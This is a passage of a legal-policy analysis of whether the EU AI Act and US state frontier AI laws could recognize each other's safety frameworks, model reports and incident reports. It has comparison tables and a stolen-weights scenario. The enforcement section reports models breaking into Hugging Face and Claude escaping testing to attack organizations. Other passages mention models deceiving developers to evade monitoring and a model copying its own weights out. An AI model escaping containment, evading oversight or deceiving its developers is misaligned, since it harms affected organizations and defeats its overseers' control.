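The EU would also need a basis in its own law to accept American reports. The AI Act gives the Commission no power to recognize a foreign AI regime, but the Commission can consider American documents when it judges whether a particular developer complies.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It is separate from the package on data rules, which is still under negotiation. The amendments mostly delay and simplify the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They do not change frontier developers' duties, but they remove the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice.

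Suppose Meta, which has not signed the Code of Practice, sends the AI Office the frontier AI framework it publishes for California. The AI Act allows the Office to treat the framework as evidence that Meta meets its European duties. It leaves some room for the Office to accept the framework as the document the EU requires, so that Meta would not have to write another. It provides no basis for the Commission to find California's law as a whole good enough that any developer complying with it also satisfies the AI Act.

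| Provision of the AI Act | What it could do for an American document | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 53(4) and 55(2), on other ways to show compliance | Let a developer submit it as evidence | The Commission judges each developer separately |
| Article 56, on codes of practice | Let a revised Code accept it in part | The Code must still cover the Act's duties |
| Article 40, on European standards | Give it legal weight if it follows a standard that the EU has adopted | Frontier models apparently have no such standard yet |
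| Article 41, on rules that fill in for missing standards | Help a developer show that its own methods are at least as good | The Commission must first have written such rules |
| Article 39, on foreign testing bodies | Nothing directly | It covers only high-risk systems and requires an international agreement |
| Article 78, on confidentiality | Let the Commission exchange confidential files about it with a foreign regulator | The two sides need a confidentiality arrangement |

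### A Californian framework as evidence

The safety and security framework and the model report come from the Code, and the Act's articles on frontier models do not mention them. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they meet these requirements. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

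That wording does not exclude a document written for another government, so Meta could submit its Californian framework. The framework would be most useful as evidence of Meta's general methods, such as how it sets danger thresholds and protects its model's weights. It would also be stronger evidence than a voluntary policy, because California can fine Meta for not following it.

The framework would still leave gaps. It describes a company's procedures, so Meta would have to add the model's test results. The published version may contain redactions, but Meta could send the full text, since the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. The framework also doesn't have to cover risks that California does not regulate, such as harmful manipulation.

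The Commission would probably judge Meta against the Code even though Meta has not signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and to leave a safety margin. They must also forecast when their models will pass the highest level reached so far. If Meta's framework contained no such forecast, Meta would have to explain why its other measures were enough. The simplest way to present this would be a table that lists each European duty, cites the passage of the framework that meets it and adds whatever is missing. The CFTC requires similar work from applicants asking it to recognize foreign capital rules.

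A favorable assessment would be less useful to Meta than a CFTC order is to a swap dealer. The articles on alternative means set no deadline for the Commission and do not require it to issue a formal decision. The assessment would also cover only Meta, whereas any eligible dealer can use a CFTC order. If another company that had not signed the Code submitted a framework written under the same Californian law, the Commission would have to do a new assessment.

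Meta would also remain within reach of European law, because a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the model's technical documentation available to the AI Office for ten years.

The Commission can turn some of the promises in a Californian framework into European obligations, although it cannot enforce them as Californian law. If it has serious concerns about a model, it can hold talks with the developer before requesting corrective measures, and it can make legally binding any commitments the developer offers to reduce the risk. The Omnibus gave the AI Office a similar power over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. These powers would help in a dispute over a particular danger, but they are too cumbersome for routine reports.

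### Could one document serve both sides?

Signatories could benefit more from a change to the Code. OpenAI writes a European framework and model report because the Code requires them, and the Code can be changed without new legislation. Under Article 56, the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account when it helps draw up codes, and encourage revisions as new standards emerge. A revised Code could therefore let OpenAI submit its Californian framework with a European supplement, as Canadian companies do with their prospectuses in the United States.

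When signatories of the existing Code look for possible risks, their sources already include guidance from the international network of AI institutes, if the network's members have officially endorsed it. This affects which risks a developer considers, but does not let the developer reuse a foreign report.

A revised Code could change the form of the documents more easily than their substance, because the Commission must assess whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The revised Code could not, for example, drop incident reports or the assessment of risks at Union level. Because signatories now send the AI Office their complete framework within five business days of finalizing it, a supplement to a published Californian framework would also have to include any text the developer had redacted.

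The Act itself prescribes what some other documents must contain or look like. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data on the AI Office's template, so a document prepared for California would not suffice unless the Office changed the template. The technical documentation must contain at least the items listed in an annex. The Commission can amend that annex in light of "evolving technological developments", but this would be a weak justification for shortening the list to match California's rules.

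Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power. According to its preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that signatories comply with the Act, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The change matters little for recognition, since the Commission would have been approving a European code rather than a foreign law. But an arrangement with California written into the Code would now lack the legal backing of a formal decision.

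A European standard would provide firmer support. Under Article 40, European standards bodies write a standard at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. A developer that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the duties it covers. European bodies often adopt international standards as their own. If they adopted one for assessing frontier risks, Meta could use the same method in the EU and the US and describe it in its Californian framework, as California already requires for international standards. This would come close to the shared accounting standards that the SEC accepts.

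But it could take years. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems partly because the standards for them were late. The AI Act also directs standard-setters to take account of international standards only where they are consistent with the EU's values, fundamental rights and interests.

If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. A developer that does not follow them must justify that its own approach meets the Act's duties to a level "at least equivalent". This comparison covers one developer's methods, whereas financial equivalence covers a foreign jurisdiction's rules. Meta could therefore defend a test it had designed for California without the Commission having to rule on Californian law.

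### The missing equivalence power

In EU financial law, the Commission can make an equivalence decision only where an article authorizes it. The AI Act has no such article for foreign AI rules. Article 97 lists the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts, which supplement a law or amend its less essential parts. These powers cover, among other things, the computing threshold for systemic risk, the criteria for designating models and the contents of technical documentation. The Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26 operations, the American states' threshold, if technical progress justified it. That would reduce the number of models that only the EU covers, but developers still covered by the Act would have to file in Europe.

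EU lawmakers do know how to write an equivalence clause. The Omnibus contains three provisions that accept work done under other EU laws:

- **Article 2(13)** tells the Commission to limit some duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, where EU product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027.
- **Article 42(3)** treats a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.
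- **Article 27(4)** lets an organization that must assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment it has already carried out.

Article 27(4) comes closest to what frontier developers would want, because it lets an organization reuse part of one report in another. But in all three cases, EU lawmakers control both laws and the Court of Justice interprets both. EU lawmakers could fix the problem themselves if a change to the Cyber Resilience Act weakened cybersecurity, but not if California weakened SB 53.

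The Commission could try to achieve something similar through a policy statement, for example by announcing that it will normally accept a complete Californian framework as good evidence on a list of points. Developers could then plan their documents with more confidence. But a policy statement cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes. If the Commission in practice stopped applying Article 55 to companies that complied with Californian law, a member state or the Parliament could argue in court that it had exceeded its powers.

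### What would an amendment need?

The Omnibus gives an idea of how long an amendment might take. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). Just over eight months is quick for EU legislation. Lawmakers had a strong reason to hurry because the original rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August, and a recognition clause would have no such deadline.

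Under the EU treaties, lawmakers can delegate only the non-essential elements of a law to the Commission, so they would have to settle the main questions themselves. They could start from Article 2(13) and specify which duties a foreign report can satisfy and how much protection the foreign law must give. They should require that the foreign law binds the developer and that the AI Office can obtain the unredacted report. They would also need to preserve the Commission's powers to question developers, test models and impose fines.

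The clause would also have to specify whether an American state can qualify. EU financial laws generally refer to "third countries", and California is not a country. The GDPR avoids this problem by letting the Commission find that a territory or sector within a country protects data adequately. Without similar wording, an AI clause might be useless until Congress passed a federal disclosure law.

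Lawmakers would then have to choose who could block a decision. If the Commission recognized foreign rules through a delegated act, either the Parliament or the Council could stop it within three months, and either could extend that period by another three. If the Commission used an implementing act, as it does in finance, representatives of the member states would vote and the Parliament would have no veto. The Parliament would probably prefer a delegated act, while a foreign government might prefer a process with fewer possible vetoes.

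The EU could also make an international agreement with the United States. Such an agreement binds the EU's institutions and takes precedence over ordinary EU legislation, so the EU could use it to recognize US rules without first amending the AI Act. The Council would have to authorize the talks, and the Parliament would probably have to consent to the agreement. This option depends on the US federal government wanting an agreement and being able to commit the states to it.

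### Foreign testers and confidential files

Article 39 provides for international agreements for a different purpose, the certification of AI systems. In the EU, organizations called notified bodies certify many products before sale. Article 39 lets a foreign testing body do this work for AI systems if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127, an explanatory passage in the Act, encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements of this kind.

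Notified bodies have no role in the Act's rules on frontier models, so Article 39 would not help an American evaluator test them. Even for high-risk systems, many developers do not need an outside certifier. A company that makes software for screening job applicants, for example, checks its own compliance. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

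Article 78, which the Omnibus did not change, is more useful because it also covers confidential information about frontier models. The Commission may exchange such information with regulators from other countries once a confidentiality arrangement is in place. But the same article lets the AI Office request only data strictly necessary for its own work, so it could not demand a file from OpenAI just because California wanted to see it. The Office must also delete data it no longer needs, so if California planned to rely on the Office's copy of a report, it would have to ask how long that copy would be kept.

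The article refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries", which might not cover a state emergency agency. The Omnibus also restricts the AI Office to AI Act purposes when it uses information obtained through its new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The Office therefore probably could not give California evidence about a chatbot to use in the state's own case against the developer.

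### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on frontier models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, have them withdrawn from the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their yearly sales.

Its first major test concerns incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. According to Uuk, its later questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission said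 only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment, since the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that reading some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A developer could argue that this duty begins only when the model reaches the market.

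If the developers are right, the summaries of in-house risks they file in California may contain information the AI Office cannot demand. The AI Office would have a stronger reason to seek California's cooperation.

For now, the Commission seems unlikely to rely heavily on another regulator. It has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents they had already disclosed, and it is under pressure to check more for itself. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Accepting a Californian report that no American official had checked would not address that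 concern.

But the Commission could accept American documents and still investigate the company that wrote them. If it treated OpenAI's Californian framework as background, it could still ask what happened at Hugging Face and fine OpenAI for breaching the AI Act. The Commission may also need to save its specialists' time, and reading two versions of the same framework is a poor use of it. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, which suggests that lawmakers worried it might lack them.

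A more basic difficulty is that the AI Office lacks experience. The CFTC knew which warning notices it wanted from European dealers because it already required them from American ones. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August and may not yet know which details it needs from a model report. Its first investigations should help it find out. If it repeatedly has to ask developers for the same facts missing from their Californian reports, it will know to ask for them in a European supplement.

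## Which EU and US duties are close enough to recognize?

Even if lawmakers let EU and US state officials accept each other's documents, the officials would still have to decide which documents are good enough. Their answers would vary by duty and by which side's rules the document was written for. The AI Office usually requires more than the states do, so a European document would often satisfy a state official, but an American one would seldom satisfy the AI Office.

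The three state laws share a core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so the table gives California's duties in full and lists only where New York's and Illinois's differ. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, but the table includes it because it would close several gaps. The entries follow the legal texts, including the copies of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and of California's statute in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

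| Duty | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York and Illinois, where different | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | | Above 10^26 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Any that puts such a model on the EU market | Yearly revenue above $500 million | | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development; extra duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |
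| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from such weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | | As California, plus help with cyber weapons |
| Framework | Full text to the AI Office within five business days | Published, with redactions | New York: more detail. Illinois: from 2028 | Published; full text of redacted documents to the Commerce Department |
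| Model report | Full report to the AI Office, with a case that the risks are acceptable | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | Illinois: summaries in machine-readable form | Published, machine-readable; full text of redacted reports to Commerce |
| Incident reports | AI Office, in 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days | State authorities, in 72 hours | Commerce, in 72 hours |
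| Outside checks | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | None required, but the report must say how far outsiders were involved | Illinois: yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Internal use | Part of the framework and model report | Risk summary to the state, normally every three months | | Risk summary to Commerce, normally every three months |

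### Which differences matter most?

The AI Act covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but none of the American texts do. The AI Office could not accept an American report on that model, because no American law would require one.

The states' revenue test leaves another gap. A young company could spend $2 billion training an advanced model before earning much revenue. The states would require it to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not to publish a framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House bill also counts spending, so it would require a framework from this company once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

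The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the EU to reconsider its threshold. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The EU would probably have to change its threshold for the two to match, because the federal bill lets officials raise the American one but not lower it.

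Harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks that METR lists under the Code, but none of the American laws covers it. The EU and state rules also differ on cyberattacks. The state laws count an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so they exclude attacks that a criminal directs step by step, however much the model helped. The EU's category includes such help, and the FRONTIER Act would partly include it.

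The two sides also differ in how much reasoning they require from developers. Suppose tests show that a new model gives biology students useful help with a dangerous virus. California requires the developer to publish a summary of the assessment and its results and to follow its own framework, but not to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, the developer has to make that argument before it can release the model. It must measure the model against the risk levels in its framework, with a safety margin, and give the AI Office a report that justifies the release in detail and explains what would invalidate the justification. For each relevant test, the developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so officials can judge the results themselves.

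Developers choose their own risk levels, so the Code does not guarantee caution. But the AI Office can see their reasoning and dispute it, which is much harder for someone who reads only a Californian summary.

The AI Office may not see everything either, because the Code allows redactions required by national security laws that apply to a developer. For example, an American company that tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with the US government might have to withhold classified results.

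### What if someone steals a model's weights?

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a model that all these laws cover. The developer, which has signed the Code, discovers the theft at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027. Nobody has been hurt. Suppose also that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act and its reporting duty is in force.

| Law | Is a report due? | To whom and by when | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
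| EU Code | Yes, on the Code's wording | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, by 6 March | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response, and any advice for the authorities |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody, unless the theft leads to death or injury | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody, unless the theft leads to death or injury | Nothing |
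| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Nobody, unless the theft leads to death or injury | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The Commerce Department, by 9 a.m. on 4 March | The date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the regulations require |

The developer's European duties would continue after the first report. If it filed on 6 March and the incident was still unresolved, it would have to send an update by 3 April and at least every four weeks after that. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, its final report, including a root cause analysis, would be due by 29 June.

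A developer whose model weights were stolen might dispute that it had to report the theft to the AI Office. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Recital 115 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, discusses model leaks under cybersecurity, not incident reporting. But the Code lists the theft of weights as an example of a breach that developers must report within five days. Because the weights are so valuable, their loss might also count as serious harm to property. A signatory that did not report the theft would therefore take a considerable risk.

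All three state laws cover stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Even the states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger might not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because the rule applies to a "critical safety incident" that threatens lives, and such a theft does not meet the definition of that term. It is unclear why California chose this wording, since the whistleblower section of SB 53 defines the same term more broadly, to include thefts that cause property damage or loss.

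The result could change if the model copied its own weights to an outside server. All three states require a report, even without an injury, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They exempt such behavior in a test designed to provoke it.

Now suppose the hackers use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient is injured as a result, and the developer learns of this at 9 a.m. on 20 May. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 23 May and to California by 4 June. New York and Illinois might therefore first hear of the theft 83 days after the developer discovered it.

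California could fine the developer for the theft itself if the developer had not followed the security practices in its published framework. But the state's Attorney General might not know there was anything to investigate. California therefore has good reason to want information from the AI Office, even if it never recognizes a European report.

### Which duties pass the two tests?

US swap regulators say they compare the outcomes of foreign rules, but in practice they also check individual requirements. Under an outcomes test for AI disclosures, the host would check whether a foreign document gives its officials and public roughly the information they would get under its own rules. Under a rule-by-rule test, it would check whether each of its requirements has a foreign counterpart.

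The table applies both tests. "Now" means the host could accept the foreign document or process as it stands, if it had the legal power. The states would need new legislation to get that power.

| Duty | Host | Comparable outcomes? | Do the rules match? | Recognizable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of the framework | A state | Yes | Yes | Now |
| Yearly review of the framework | AI Office | Partly | No | With conditions |
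| Framework | A state | Yes, if published | Nearly | With conditions |
| Framework | AI Office | Partly | No | With conditions |
| Model report | A state | Yes, if published | Nearly | With conditions |
| Model report | AI Office | No | No | No |
| Reports of deaths and serious injuries | California | Yes | Nearly | Now |
| Reports of deaths and serious injuries | New York or Illinois | Yes, but too late | No | With conditions |
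| Reports of deaths and serious injuries | AI Office | Partly | No | With conditions |
| Reports of stolen weights without injury | AI Office | No | No | No |
| Reports of models that deceive their developers | A state | No | No | No |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Either side | No | No | No |
| Internal-use summaries | A state | No | No | No |

Only two duties are close enough to recognize now. Both are modest, and in both cases a US state would be recognizing compliance with the EU's Code. One is the Code's requirement that signatories assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, which covers everything in the states' yearly review. The AI Office would want more than a Californian review, because the Code also requires a record of any failures to follow the framework.

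California could also accept European reports of deaths and serious injuries. Developers must send these to the AI Office within 10 or 15 days, and California allows 15. The European report contains much more than the short description California requires, though the developer might have to add whether the incident involved its internal use of the model. California could keep its separate 24-hour rule for emergencies. New York and Illinois could accept the same report only if the developer filed it within 72 hours.

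The EU and the states have overlapping lists of reportable incidents, but neither list fully contains the other. The AI Office could use a state report of a death as a first notice if it arrived in time and the developer then supplied the missing details. It would have no such report for a harmless theft of weights, because the states do not require one. Similarly, the states might have no EU incident report to use when a model deceives its developer. If no serious harm follows, the Code might treat the deception as a near miss, which can require an updated model report but not necessarily an incident report.

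Frameworks are closer, because the European version covers nearly all the topics that California lists, and the remaining differences, such as how the developer uses national standards, are easy to fix. The AI Office would need a longer supplement to a Californian framework, covering manipulation, human-directed cyberattacks, forecasts of when models will reach higher risk levels, and any redacted text.

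Whether a model report is close enough to recognize depends largely on which jurisdiction it was written for. A Californian report fails both tests in the EU because it contains summaries, whereas the AI Office requires the test results and the argument for release. A European report contains more than enough information for California, but it might lack minor items such as the languages the model supports, in which case it would fail a strict rule-by-rule test.

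Secrecy is a more serious problem. In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls for reporting that gives "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. Public access is therefore one of the law's intended outcomes. A confidential report would fail the outcomes test however detailed it was, so California would have to make publication a condition of recognition.

A developer can already avoid much of the duplicate work without recognition. It can write the European report first, remove the sensitive parts, add the few extra items California requires, and publish the result as its Californian report. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that marks which parts come from the Code, and a developer could mark the state requirements in the same way. Recognition by the states would therefore save less work than one might expect from the number of matching duties.

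The duties on outside checks are not close enough to recognize, because the Code's evaluators test the model, while the Illinois auditor checks only the developer's procedures. Internal-use summaries are not close enough either, because the EU has no equivalent regular report. The model report covers how a developer uses its model, but it is due only when the model goes on the market, and a company could use a powerful model in-house for months before then.

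The FRONTIER Act would improve several of these results. The AI Office could accept a federal report of stolen weights as a first notice, because the federal report would be due two days before the European one. The Commerce Department would also hold the full text of redacted reports and receive independent assessments of whether the largest developers had reduced their risks enough.

The federal bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Code requires the developer to justify the risk against risk levels the developer has set, with a safety margin. A very useful model could therefore pass the federal test at a level of risk that the developer's European framework would not allow. The AI Office could recognize the evidence behind a federal assessment, but it should not automatically adopt the conclusion.

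### Can a voluntary Code count as a home rule?

The CFTC does not let a swap dealer replace an American rule with a foreign one that it follows voluntarily. If California applied the same condition, the Code would meet it only in part. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and according to the Future of Life Institute's copy, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

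The AI Act's own duties, however, bind every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. If OpenAI withdrew, the AI Office could still require it to show that it met those duties and fine it if it did not. Incident reporting in the EU therefore does not raise the CFTC's main worry, which was that a firm could stop complying and no home regulator could do anything about it.

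Only the Code requires the framework and model report. A developer that left the Code could replace its model report with other evidence, and California might then be relying on a document that no longer existed.

California could solve this by accepting European documents only from current signatories and requiring notice before a company withdraws. It could also make a breach of the Code a breach of state law, as it already does for any federal incident rule a developer chooses to follow. California would then have to interpret the Code itself, and could disagree with the AI Office.

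The AI Office would have less trouble with the American documents, because state law requires them. It would still have to exclude developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, because they may publish frameworks voluntarily but have no duty to follow them.

### Who has proposed recognition?

OpenAI made the most direct proposal. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, the company wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains only a narrow clause on federal rules for incident reporting. OpenAI's proposal would have covered far more, but it appeared to require only a company's signature, so California would have needed another rule for companies that signed the Code and then ignored it.

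The Code's lead drafters want closer alignment instead. They called the safety chapter a possible "starting point for global standards" and urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also thought the chapter might indicate which practices will shape global expectations. The Code's introduction already lets signatories rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover its provisions.

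### What are the objections?

The frontier duties in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act overlap more than some skeptics think, especially in their frameworks. Fine's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* argues that the two laws have little else in common, but much of her comparison concerns the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as certification before sale, which do not apply to frontier models. She is right that the European definition of a serious incident is broader, since it includes environmental damage and violations of fundamental rights.

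Many companies would rather the EU simplified its rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. Meta refused to sign the Code that month, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The EU later delayed the high-risk rules but not the frontier duties.

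Defenders of the Code can reply that it affects only a handful of companies, most of them very large, and allows smaller firms to report in less detail. It also lets developers refer to information they have already given the AI Office instead of repeating it. Recognition would address the complaint about duplicate paperwork, but not Meta's objection to what the Code requires. If the EU stopped requiring developers to give a reasoned case for releasing a model, so that a Californian report would be enough, it would be weakening its rule rather than recognizing an equivalent one.

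Civil society groups have nearly the opposite concern, that the EU already relies too much on what developers declare about themselves. Recognition could free officials to test models, but only if the AI Office has staff who can do it. In 2025, the Code's lead drafters recommended increasing the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and its whole AI Act team to 200.

The AI Office could answer the objection more directly by accepting an American document only when someone has checked it. From 2028, it could require a developer to submit the Illinois audit report with its framework, as evidence that the developer had followed the framework. The Office would still need evaluators' results and its own power to test the model.

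Some evidence supports the fear that disclosure will sink to the weaker standard. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, later amendments repealed those provisions and adopted California's narrower definition. New York made these changes to align its law with California's, and a state that wanted the EU and California to accept the same documents could face similar pressure.

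Some rules are getting stricter, though. Illinois started from California's template and added an audit, and the FRONTIER Act would remove the injury condition for stolen weights. Recognition also puts less pressure on a host to change its rules than harmonization does, because the host can keep a stricter rule and ask for a supplement. For example, the AI Office could accept a Californian framework and still require a full model report.

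A host can protect itself further by requiring the foreign rule to be at least as strict as its own on the points that matter to it, as the Illinois General Assembly did for federal rules on incident reports and audits. But this would not help if the host's legislature had already weakened its law, as New York's did, because the foreign rule would only have to match the weakened version.
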